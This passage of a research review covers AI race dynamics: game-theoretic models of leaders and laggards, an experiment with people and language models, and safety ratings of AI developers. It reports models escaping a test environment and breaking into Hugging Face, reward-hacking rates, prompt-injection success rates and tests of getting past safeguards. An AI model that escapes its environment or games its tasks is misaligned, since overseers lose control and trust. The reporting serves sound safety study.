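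Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. The bell-curve model shows why, using two tied developers and a consolation prize of 10. When luck has a standard deviation of 5 points, each developer accepts up to a 36% chance of disaster for 5 points of progress. When the standard deviation is 20 points, the same progress is less likely to decide the race, and each accepts at most a 14% chance.

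### When the follower races and the leader waits

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) describe a race in which the follower always goes as fast as it can and the leader may choose to wait for it. They wrote it in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. They asked whether firms that care only about profit would ever do this without government intervention.

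In the model, two firms each develop an AI system at any speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and can change speed at any time. The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle. It rises at a fixed speed, g, which is slower than racing. Disaster is possible only while the more capable system is above the threshold, and it permanently ends both firms' profits. The risk stays the same or rises as that system gets further above the threshold.

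The follower's progress adds no danger until it catches up, since the danger depends only on the most capable system. Progress also raises the follower's profit, so it has a strong incentive to race. If the follower slowed down, the leader would be less willing to wait.

The leader faces a different choice because its own speed determines the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's "pacing equilibrium", the leader may race to some distance above the threshold and then pause until safety or its rival catches up. In one of their examples, the threshold rises at half of racing speed, and the leader starts on it with a capability of 0.20 while the follower starts at 0.10. The leader advances at half speed, giving up its lead to avoid a disaster that would end its profits. The follower races until they draw level at 0.30, and then both advance at the speed of the threshold.

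The leader sometimes keeps racing even in this equilibrium. A system already above the threshold stays dangerous during a pause, so pausing lowers the risk only as safety research catches up. If safety research is too far behind, the wait would be so long that the leader does better to keep racing.

Whether pacing is possible depends on the hazard, the rate at which disasters occur. Fudenberg and Koh summarise it as an effective hazard, the constant rate at which racing from the threshold would be worth as much as it is under the actual risk, which may rise. In their profit formula, a unit of a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate α, and a unit of its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate, β. The table gives the three regions, with an example in which α = 0.6, β = 0.4, g = 0.5 and time is in years.

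| Effective hazard | In the example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 10% a year | Racing is an equilibrium, and firms level at the threshold never pace permanently |
| Between the two limits | 10% to 30% a year | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 30% a year | Pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not |

The lower limit comes from comparing two firms that pace together with two that race together. In the example, the racing firms' profits grow 10 percentage points a year faster, so pacing isn't worthwhile if the hazard is below 10%. The upper limit applies to a firm whose rival will race whatever happens. Slowing down then reduces the firm's growth by 30 percentage points, because its own progress slows while its rival's does not. If the hazard is above 30%, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even though its rival won't.

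In the middle region, the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, a leader that slows until its rival catches up, and then has to race, ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start. Yet both firms would prefer that both pace. Pacing is easier to sustain when safety progresses faster, the hazard is higher or the firms are more patient.

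A race is harder to avoid when firms can hide their capabilities. In another version of the model, a firm sees its rival's capability only after a delay, when the rival deploys its system. A firm that secretly starts to race can therefore build a lead before its rival responds. Such delays occur in practice, as with Anthropic's unreleased internal model.

Firms cannot sustain pacing at any delay if the hazard is below the lower limit, and they can sustain it at any delay if the hazard is above the upper limit. Between the limits, they can sustain it only if the delay is short enough, provided that the hazard never rises above the upper limit. In the example, with a constant hazard above the threshold and a discount rate of 30% a year, the longest delay at which firms can sustain pacing is about six months if the hazard is 12% a year and nearly three years if it is 20%.

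The follower in this model races but does not cut safety, because neither firm controls the threshold. Both firms also have the same threshold, so a follower with poor safeguards is no more dangerous than a careful one. If a weaker system with poor safeguards could cause a disaster by itself, racing would no longer be harmless for the follower.

### When a laggard uses a technology before it is safe

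A laggard may be able to cause a disaster with a system less capable than the leader's. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that must decide whether to use a risky technology before they have learned how to reduce its risks. In the model, when the rivals are only moderately adversarial or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard doesn't use the technology unless it catches up with the leader. But a capable laggard with a highly adversarial rival may use it while still behind.

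This resembles the results in the first table. A laggard with a consolation prize holds back when it is far behind, because it would lose more in a disaster than it could hope to win. It accepts much more danger when it is close enough to win and would have little if it lost. The resemblance ends when the loser gets nothing, because even a laggard with no hope of winning then gambles in the bell-curve example.

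In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) consider a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of leadership are high, the bargain can prevent a race only if the laggard is neither too far behind the leader nor too close to it.

A laggard may also race because it distrusts the leader. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players who each decide whether to be the first to deploy a very powerful AI. The first to deploy pays a cost, I. With probability π the AI is safe and worth V, of which the follower receives a share, S. Otherwise, each player suffers a loss of D. The advantage of going first is

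[(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I] − [SπV − (1 − π)D] = (1 − 2S)πV − I.

The loss from a disaster cancels out. Suppose that V is 100, S is 10%, π is 50%, I is 10 and D is 200. The player who deploys first expects to lose 65, and the other expects to lose 95. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but each would rather deploy first than second. The advantage of 30 would be the same if the disaster were ten times as bad, but it shrinks as the follower's share rises and disappears before that share reaches half.

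Tan gets this result by assuming that if a player waits, its rival will deploy anyway and the chance of disaster will stay the same. If waiting gave both players more time for safety research, the danger would not cancel out of the choice between deploying and waiting. Tan notes that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach the opposite conclusion for players who can still choose to cooperate. In their model, cooperation can be stable when the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first.

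The two players in Tan's model are equal except when they disagree about safety. If a player believes that its own AI has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's only 40%, a possible loss of 200 from a disaster adds 20 to the advantage of going first. This motive grows stronger as the possible disaster gets worse. A trailing developer that considers the leader careless could therefore race out of concern for safety, although the leader may consider the trailing developer careless too.

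### Models in which nobody starts behind

Many models of AI races make the competitors identical, so they can't show whether a laggard behaves differently from a leader. They are still useful for estimating how much pressure comes from the race itself.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three identical companies during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses a fixed share of its computing power to spend on making its systems more capable. A faster company is more likely to win a commercial prize but adds to a hazard that threatens all three.

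A company slows down by a month only if this reduces the total hazard enough to outweigh getting its reward a month later and being less likely to win the prize. It counts only the part of the reduction that protects its own reward, which is a third when there are three companies. Under a common rule, all three slow down together, so their chances of winning don't change. In Gan's main example, a racing company accepts a month of delay only if it removes at least 8.3 percentage points of cumulative hazard, while under a common rule the threshold is only 0.25 points.

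In Gan's model, the three companies get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint reward would lengthen the period to 69 months and lower the chance to 6%. The model doesn't predict how dangerous the real race is, because the 75% is an input that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan also chose the strength of the contest so that companies would spend half of their computing power on research.

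A smaller prize slows the race. When the contested prize falls from half of the companies' total value to a quarter, each company cuts the share of computing power it uses for research from 50% to 8%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49%. Halving the advantage of arriving early has almost the same effect. The chance of catastrophe also rises from 53% with two companies to 81% with four.

Restraint by one company achieves much less. If one of the three almost stops its research, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35% of computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. Gan finds that rivals can instead respond to slight restraint by speeding up if the prize is small enough compared with what every company keeps.

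In Gan's payoff formula, companies have the strongest reason to race when they are level, and being behind gives a company no extra reason to hurry. In the main example, arriving a month earlier improves a company's chance of winning. That improvement raises its expected reward by about 2.5% when all three companies are level, and by about 2.1% when it is a year behind or a year ahead of two level rivals. These figures cover only part of the calculation, since an unequal race could also change the hazard. Gan also acknowledges that visible leads could alter the results.

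*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also studies how competition affects safety. According to Gan, it finds that splitting an industry's fixed resources among more developers shifts those resources towards speed. Fudenberg and Koh say that developers in the model make a single decision that they can't revise. A developer therefore can't fall behind and then change course.

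*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, by Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), models developers that differ in how many rivals they have, but not in their position in the race. Each follows either a safe or an unsafe strategy throughout the race, and the more successful strategy tends to spread as developers copy one another. Suppose unsafe development is one and a half times as fast as safe development and the prize for finishing first is large. If all developers have the same number of rivals, unsafe development tends to spread when its chance of disaster is below about 78%, although developers as a group would do better with safe development whenever that chance is above 33%.

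Cimpeanu and colleagues found that unsafe development was much less common when a few developers had many more connections than the rest. This is a kind of inequality, but a well-connected developer may be ahead or behind in the race. A disaster in this model harms only the developers that took the risk.

In patent-race models, followers choose a more variable line of research. None of the models by Armstrong and colleagues, Fudenberg and Koh, or Gan gives the laggard that option, which could make it less willing to cut safety. In the bell-curve example with a gap of 10 points and a consolation prize of 10, the laggard accepts up to a 50% chance of disaster for 5 points of progress. If it can first raise the standard deviation from 5 to 20 with an unusual research project, its chance of winning rises to 30.9% without any cut in safety, and its limit for the same progress falls to an 18% chance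 of disaster. The contest is then closer, so the leader's limit rises from 2% to 9%.

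## Do people and language models cut safety when they fall behind in experiments?

There is only weak evidence that people cut safety because they have fallen behind. In the main experiment, participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often only in some circumstances, and their rival's last move predicted their choices better than being behind did. Language models that played the same game differed too much from one another to support a general answer.

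### The rules of the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired participants online and asked each to play a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps, and then saw each other's choice. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The player with more steps at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

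Unsafe also pays 1.4 units more than Safe in the same round, whatever the rival does. But choosing it raises the risk of a setback, which wipes out everything the player has earned in the race. Only a player who wins or ties can suffer a setback, and a loser always keeps their pay from each round. The risk is the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe, multiplied by their group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a winner in the 60% group who chose Unsafe in a third of rounds faces a 20% risk.

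The table shows what a player can expect to earn, in units, from four simple combinations of strategies.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

When the maximum risk is 60% or 90%, both players do much better if both stay Safe, but each has an incentive to choose Unsafe occasionally. In a nine-round race, a player who chooses Unsafe once against a rival who never does wins by half a step. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, that player's risk of a setback is only 10%, and their expected earnings are about 99 units.

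### The predictions that failed

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in May 2024, before they collected any data. They expected participants to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. But about 56% of choices were Unsafe in both groups.

The researchers also expected people's general attitude to risk to affect their choices in the race. Before the race, each participant picked one of six coin-flip gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. The gamble participants picked did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

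After seeing the first results, the researchers added the group with a maximum risk of 10%. This group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more than the other two groups. But 69% of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the group with a maximum risk of 60%. The difference in Unsafe choices was no longer significant in a regression that accounted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk. Making Unsafe more dangerous therefore had a small effect at most.

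### What participants responded to

The researchers then searched for other patterns in 2,888 decisions that 338 people made from the second round onwards. Patterns found this way are weaker evidence than successful predictions, because a search can turn up coincidences.

Participants tended to copy their rival's last move, and this was the clearest pattern. Someone who would choose Unsafe half the time after the rival played Safe would choose it about 70% of the time after the rival played Unsafe. Participants who opened with Unsafe also chose it somewhat more often later.

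The effect of being behind is less certain. After a round in which both players chose Safe, participants were more likely to choose Unsafe the further behind they were. Adjusting for each participant's first-round choice, each extra step of lead lowered the estimated log-odds of choosing Unsafe by 0.296 (p = 0.048, just under the usual 5% threshold). Without that adjustment, the estimated decrease was 0.238 and not statistically significant (p = 0.113).

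The effect also depends on what happened in the previous round. The table's figures come from adding up the regression's coefficients for each case and applying the total to someone who would choose Unsafe half the time when neither ahead nor behind.

| Previous round | Change in log-odds per step of lead | Chooses Unsafe when one step ahead | Chooses Unsafe when one step behind |
|---|---|---|---|
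| Both chose Safe | −0.30 | 43% | 57% |
| Only the rival chose Unsafe | −0.08 | 48% | 52% |
| Only the participant chose Unsafe | +0.17 | 54% | 46% |
| Both chose Unsafe | +0.21 | 55% | 45% |

Participants who were behind chose Unsafe noticeably more often only after both players had chosen Safe. After choosing Unsafe themselves, participants who were behind were, if anything, more careful than those who were ahead. The evidence that a participant's own last move changes the effect of being behind (p = 0.011) is stronger than the evidence for the effect itself.

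The finding in the paper's title therefore applies to a minority of rounds. Since 58% of all decisions were Unsafe, both players can have chosen Safe in at most about 42% of rounds. When the researchers estimated a single effect of position for all rounds, it was slightly positive but not significant, so participants who were ahead may have chosen Unsafe slightly more often.

The researchers had also preregistered a regression that allows each pair its own tendency to choose Unsafe. In that regression, the effects of position (p = 0.064) and of the rival's last move (p = 0.057) after a Safe choice narrowly miss significance.

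### Catching up, copying or giving up

Even if the effect is real, the reason for it is unclear. A participant loses ground only by choosing Safe in a round when the rival chooses Unsafe. If they then switch to Unsafe, they may be trying to catch up, copying the rival or retaliating.

Trailing participants may also have given up on winning. A loser can't suffer a setback, so a participant who no longer expects to win can choose Unsafe and earn an extra 1.4 units a round without any risk. Participants who have given up will then make the same choice as those who are desperate to win.

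With a maximum risk of 90%, a participant can earn more by staying behind. Against a rival who always chooses Unsafe, a participant who plays Safe once and then Unsafe for eight rounds finishes half a step behind and keeps 16.6 units. Matching the rival in every round would lead to a tie, but the risk of a setback would reduce expected earnings to 6.8 units.

Fernández Domingos and Han also built a computer model in which successful strategies spread through a population. One of its four strategies always plays Safe and another always plays Unsafe. The other two open with either Safe or Unsafe and then copy the rival's last move. None of the strategies depends on the gap between the players, so the model can't support the claim that falling behind matters. It also fits the data well only if success has little influence on which strategies spread. When success matters more, the model predicts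 nearly universal Unsafe play with a maximum risk of 60% and almost no Unsafe play with a maximum risk of 90%, whereas people behaved much the same in both groups.

### Why winners chose Unsafe more often than losers

In the same data, winners chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse*). Every Unsafe choice adds half a step, so an outright winner must have chosen Unsafe more often than the loser. The gap is therefore not evidence against the idea that falling behind encourages Unsafe play.

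In a nine-round race, for example, Anna plays Unsafe for the first five rounds and Safe for the last four, while Ben does the reverse. Anna wins by 11.5 steps to 11. She plays Unsafe in 56% of rounds and Ben in 44%, even though he plays it only when he is well behind and she stops once she is well ahead.

This also makes the effect of position hard to measure. People who habitually choose Unsafe tend to get ahead and then keep choosing it, which could mask a tendency for others to choose it when they fall behind. This masking may explain why the estimated effect grew when the researchers accounted for first-round choices, and the true effect could be even larger. A better test would be to randomly assign some participants to start behind.

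### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues, who include Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models play the game. Each played 30 races against a copy of itself. Five of the seven were small, cheap models rather than their developers' most capable ones.

The researchers also tested how well five pieces of information predicted each player's next choice: the player's own last move, the rival's last move, the gap, the maximum risk and the round number. The table shows how much the predictions depended on two of them.

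| Player | Unsafe choices in rounds 1–5 | Reliance on rival's last move | Reliance on gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | 48% | 14% |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 15% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73–83% | 34% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% | 13% |

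GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe almost as often as people did, but its choices had little to do with the rival's last move. The figures for the gap don't show whether being behind made Unsafe more or less likely. The 43% figure for Claude Opus 5 is also misleading, because that model chose Unsafe almost always when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. Its rival was a copy that did the same, so the rival's move only revealed the level of risk. For people, the predictions were only slightly better than guessing.

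People also varied more than any of the models. Pham and colleagues grouped the first five rounds of every race by similarity of play and found eleven patterns. Human participants showed all eleven, while the Claude Opus 5 players showed only two. Some people may therefore respond strongly to being behind while others ignore it, a difference that an average would hide.

### Races with three to five players

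The researchers ran larger races with only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano. When given no instructions about how to treat risk, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was in the lead. For GPT-5.4-nano the figures were 87% and 84%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The result for GPT-5-nano fits the claim that laggards take more risk, but the definition of a leader may exaggerate it. Pham and colleagues counted anyone tied for first place as a leader. If all the players keep choosing Safe, they stay tied and all count as leaders, which makes leaders look careful.

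The pattern reversed when the researchers told GPT-5-nano to play an executive who likes risk. Leaders then chose Unsafe 63% of the time and players in last place 50%. The researchers suspect that frequent Unsafe play had put the leaders ahead, as with the human winners. The instruction affected choices far more than position did. Across the models tested with such instructions, switching from the most cautious character to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points.

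It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers checked this in detail only for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that is not one of the seven. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules but only 37% of those that required working out the current state of the race. A model that makes such mistakes may fail to detect that it is behind.

In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six models play Texas Hold'em and cut one player's chips from 1,000 to 500 or 100. Most models played more cautiously with fewer chips. They entered fewer hands, and several also raised less often. However, the instructions mentioned no prize for finishing first, so a model with few chips had no particular reason to gamble on catching up.

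### How the race differs from AI development

In most of the AI race models in the previous section, a disaster takes away every competitor's reward. In this experiment, a setback harms only the winner, so a participant who stays behind can choose Unsafe without risk. A trailing AI developer could lose its own consolation prize in a disaster it contributed to, which might make it more careful than the participants were. But it would bear only part of the harm, which might make it less careful.

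The stakes were also tiny. Choosing Unsafe earned a participant an extra 2.8p a round, and a setback could not reduce the £2 they received for taking part. Since every participant had a rival, the experiment can't separate the effect of competition on Unsafe play from that of the extra pay.

The participants were members of the public, not executives with a company to protect. The role-playing game Intelligence Rising, in which teams play governments and AI companies, has attracted more expert players. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) discusses 43 games held between 2020 and 2024. In at least ten, most players worked in AI development or governance. Company teams typically stressed safety to governments but often gave it a low priority in private.

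These are the recollections of three people who helped design the game and ran it. They don't say whether trailing companies neglected safety more than leading ones. They do report that when the race split the players into national blocs, the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI, a response to falling behind that the experiment didn't include.

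## Do AI developers behind the frontier have weaker safety practices?

The three companies with the most capable AI models in June 2026 also had the highest ratings for safety practices. But among the companies behind them, capability did not predict safety ratings. The ratings depend heavily on what companies publish, so a low score can reflect poor practices, limited disclosure or both.

### How the AI Safety Index works

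The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. It used company documents, news reports, tests by outside researchers and its own survey of the companies.

The evidence covers 37 indicators, such as whether a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities, lets outsiders test them before release and protects whistleblowers. The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangers it looks for in its models and what it will do if it finds them.

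Seven outside experts graded the companies from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0), though not every expert graded every domain. They judged all companies against the same absolute standard, and each expert chose how to weight the indicators. The Future of Life Institute averaged the grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain scores. It had not replaced this summer edition by early December.

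### How closely safety follows capability

The table lists the safety scores beside two measures of capability. The first is the score of each company's best listed model on the Artificial Analysis index on 7 June, four days after the evidence closed, as copied in MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026). The second is the March rating from Arena, a website where people vote on which model's answer is better, as given in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

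| Company | Safety score | Artificial Analysis index | Arena rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | 61.4 | 1503 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | 60.2 | 1481 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | 57.2 | 1494 |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | Not in top 14 models | – |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | 14th place | – |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | 56.6 | 1449 |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | 53.2 | 1495 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | 51.5 | 1424 |
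| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | Not in top 14 models | – |

Seven of the companies have a clear place on the Artificial Analysis list. The rank correlation between their capability and safety scores is 0.79, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship. But this correlation comes entirely from the top three companies. Among the other four it is −0.2, which can't be distinguished from a random order with so few companies.

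Safety scores also don't fall in proportion to capability. Google and Alibaba were 0.6 points apart on the Artificial Analysis index, yet Google's safety score was more than twice Alibaba's. Anthropic was 4.2 points ahead of Google on that index, but their safety scores were much closer than Google's and Alibaba's.

xAI's position depends on the measure. On Arena it was second, only 8 points behind Anthropic. A company that close to the front had little ground to make up, but it still received a failing grade. Using the Arena ratings, the correlation for the six companies listed falls to 0.6.

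The comparison also leaves out many trailing developers. The institute chose companies partly by their April Arena rankings, and included at least one from each of North America, Europe and Asia. MiniMax and Xiaomi, two Chinese companies, ranked above DeepSeek on the June list but are not in the safety index.

### Other explanations for the gap

DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, the three companies with failing grades, were all founded in 2023 and have had less time than the others to build safety teams. But age can't fully explain the gap, because Anthropic was less than three years old when it published the first safety framework, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates to September 2023. Size doesn't explain the gap either, since Meta and Alibaba could afford large safety teams.

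Some trailing companies do publish safety policies. METR's list of twelve developers that had published one includes Cohere, Naver and G42, and none of these three leads the field. A published policy may still have little force. xAI is on the list, but a reviewer for the Future of Life Institute called its policy's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because nobody has clear authority to act on them.

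Country accounts for some of the difference. Chinese companies must follow national rules on registering their algorithms, assessing security before release and labelling AI-generated content, with fines of up to 5% of turnover. The Future of Life Institute says this may partly explain why they make fewer voluntary commitments, but no binding Chinese rule explicitly covers the extreme risks that matter most in the index. The three companies with failing grades come from China, France and the United States, so country alone doesn't explain the grades. According to Fortune (2025), Max Tegmark, the institute's president, blamed poor grades in the previous edition on a lack of regulation, which would affect leaders as well as laggards.

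The views of a company's leaders may matter too. Mistral's leaders have consistently played down the dangers of frontier AI, and the company came last in the safety index. Mistral told AFP that the index doesn't suit its approach to developing open-weight models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. However, a founder's stated concern doesn't guarantee good practice. Elon Musk supported SB 1047, a proposed Californian AI safety law, but reviewers found no evidence that his company, xAI, had a meaningful safety team.

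Disclosure is the hardest explanation to rule out. The five companies that answered the survey all ranked above the four that didn't. Answering is one of the 37 indicators, but that can't account for such a complete split. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, or reviewers may have marked companies down for what they couldn't see. The institute acknowledges that it has difficulty distinguishing poor transparency from poor practice and can't independently check companies' claims.

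Removing the information-sharing grades changes the order only by swapping Z.ai and Alibaba, but the other domains also depend on what companies publish. The grades for current harms depend less on documents because they include tests of the models and a record of incidents. Z.ai and Alibaba received a C- for current harms, just below the C for OpenAI and Google. In risk assessment, where reviewers need evidence of a company's own tests, OpenAI and Google received a C+ and both Chinese companies received an F. The Chinese companies may therefore be closer to the leaders in how their models behave than in what they disclose.

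A weaker model may also need fewer precautions. A company has little reason to run expensive trials on whether its model helps people make biological weapons if the model knows little biology. The experts grade against an absolute standard, so a trailing company can get a poor grade for skipping work that its model doesn't yet require. This is a better excuse for a company several years behind than for one several months behind.

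Finally, the leaders may have better practices because they are ahead. In the Armstrong model described earlier, a team with a large lead can be safer and still win. That fits Anthropic, whose Claude Fable 5 was nearly 5 points ahead of any other developer's best model on its release in June, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). But Anthropic's safety score had been almost the same six months earlier, and all four top-rated companies had weakened earlier pledges to pause development, according to the institute and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

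### Meta's rise and xAI's fall

Changes within a company over time are better evidence than differences between companies, because a company's country and age stay much the same. Between the winter and summer editions, Meta rose from sixth to fourth place and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 |
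| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 |

The ranks exaggerate Meta's progress. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), only 0.19 points separated fourth place from eighth. Meta would have ranked fourth in the summer even if its score had stayed at 1.10, because the other four companies in the table all fell below that score.

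Meta improved its safety framework and disclosed more, but its grade for current harms fell from D+ to D-. Most of xAI's decline came from governance, which fell from D to F, and information sharing, which fell from C to D. It was also the first time xAI had not answered the survey. Its practices may have got worse, but part of the decline could reflect the missing response. The institute had also added a reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, so small changes in score may not reflect a change in conduct.

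Meta's and xAI's safety grades moved in opposite directions, but their competitive positions did not clearly do the same. If falling behind had caused xAI's safety grade to fall, xAI should have lost ground before June, but it was still second on Arena in March. In July, the two companies released new models within about a week of each other. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that both models offered unusually good performance for their price, at $0.26 per task for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and $0.31 for xAI's Grok 4.5. The companies were therefore competing on similar terms.

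The reviewers link Meta's new attitude to risk to a change of leadership. Meta may well have become more competitive over the same period, which would fit the claim that companies improve their safety as they catch up. New legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union also gave companies a reason to publish fuller frameworks. Two companies and two editions are too few to separate these causes.

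### What tests of the models show

Outside tests of models avoid some of the problems with disclosure, because a company can't improve its result by publishing more documents. But they measure only how well a particular model and its safeguards perform.

In July, the research non-profit FAR.AI tested how much it would cost an attacker to get past the safeguards of four frontier models and obtain help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the cost varied more than a hundredfold. The safeguards on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models withstood every attack, while those on xAI's and Google's were far weaker. These results support the safety index's low rating for xAI, but not its large gap between Google and xAI. However, FAR.AI tested an older model from Google than from the other three companies.

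The security company Gray Swan compared a larger group of models in December. One of its tests measures how often models engage in reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task properly. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Flash is Google's cheaper line, so its result may not apply to the company's best models.

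Google came first in another Gray Swan test, on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. Attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against an open-weight model from Nvidia. A company can therefore be among the best at preventing one hazard and among the worst at preventing another, and an overall rank does not show this.

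Gray Swan (2026) says it funds its own public tests and controls what it publishes. But the major developers are its customers, and its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, according to Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*. Those customers include xAI and Google, so commercial ties alone would not explain why OpenAI and Anthropic did best on reward hacking.

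Open-weight models make the comparison harder. A closed model's developer can add filters that block dangerous requests and answers, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without them. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes a safety index that tests closed models through the developer's own service and open-weight models without separate safety filters. This is a realistic test of what a determined attacker could do. But many trailing companies release open-weight models to win users, so a poor result may come from how they distribute their models rather than from skipping safety work to go faster.

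### Better practice and more serious incidents

The leading AI developers have the four highest safety scores, but they were also involved in the most serious incidents of 2026. In July, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Heute's *Diese KI-Modelle tricksen am häufigsten*. Anthropic, Google and Meta also had incidents that year in which models under test or in training reached outside systems.

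These incidents don't show that the leaders are more careless than their rivals. A model has to be highly capable to break out of a test environment, and the leaders have the most capable models. The leaders also run more demanding tests and may be more likely to notice and report an escape. A trailing company with poor monitoring could report no escapes because it failed to detect them.

The ratings have a weakness. Reviewers graded the companies in June, before the Hugging Face incident, and warned that nobody was examining the risks of using models inside a company closely enough. OpenAI, for example, disclosed that it had used a model widely for some time before outsiders finished testing it. This matters because a model can cause harm before its release, when most of the safeguards that outsiders test are irrelevant.

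Weak safeguards may matter less on a less capable model, because the expected damage depends on both how often safeguards fail and how much harm each failure causes. Suppose a leading model's safeguards fail against 1% of attacks, and each failure causes £100 million of damage. A trailing model's safeguards fail against 50% of attacks, but each failure causes only £1 million of damage because the model is less capable. The average damage per attack is then £1 million for the leading model and £0.5 million for the trailing one.

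A trailing model's weaker capabilities may limit the damage only briefly, given the four-month gap that Epoch AI measured between open-weight and closed models. If the trailing model in the example became as capable as the leading one is now and kept the same safeguards, the average damage would rise to £50 million per attack, unless defences had also improved. FAR.AI points out that an attacker who fails with a well-protected model can try others, so the weakest safeguards on any sufficiently capable model matter most.

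Some harms don't require a frontier model. Reviewers gave xAI an F for current harms after reports that people had used Grok to create sexual images of others, including minors. They also cited a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety. Such harm depends more on a company's safeguards and number of users than on whether it leads or trails, so weak safety practices are no less harmful at a company that is behind.

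## Does a developer's position in the race change how it trades safety against speed?

A developer's position seems to affect how careful it is, but leaders sometimes take risks and trailing developers are sometimes cautious. Two leading developers have written safety policies that depend partly on what their rivals do. In 2023 Google rushed out a chatbot when a rival threatened its lead in search, as the theory predicts. But in 2026 OpenAI halted some of its training while its best public model was slightly behind Anthropic's, and Meta delayed a model while it was trying to catch up.

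### Safety policies that depend on rivals

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic had previously committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced this with commitments for three situations.

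| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
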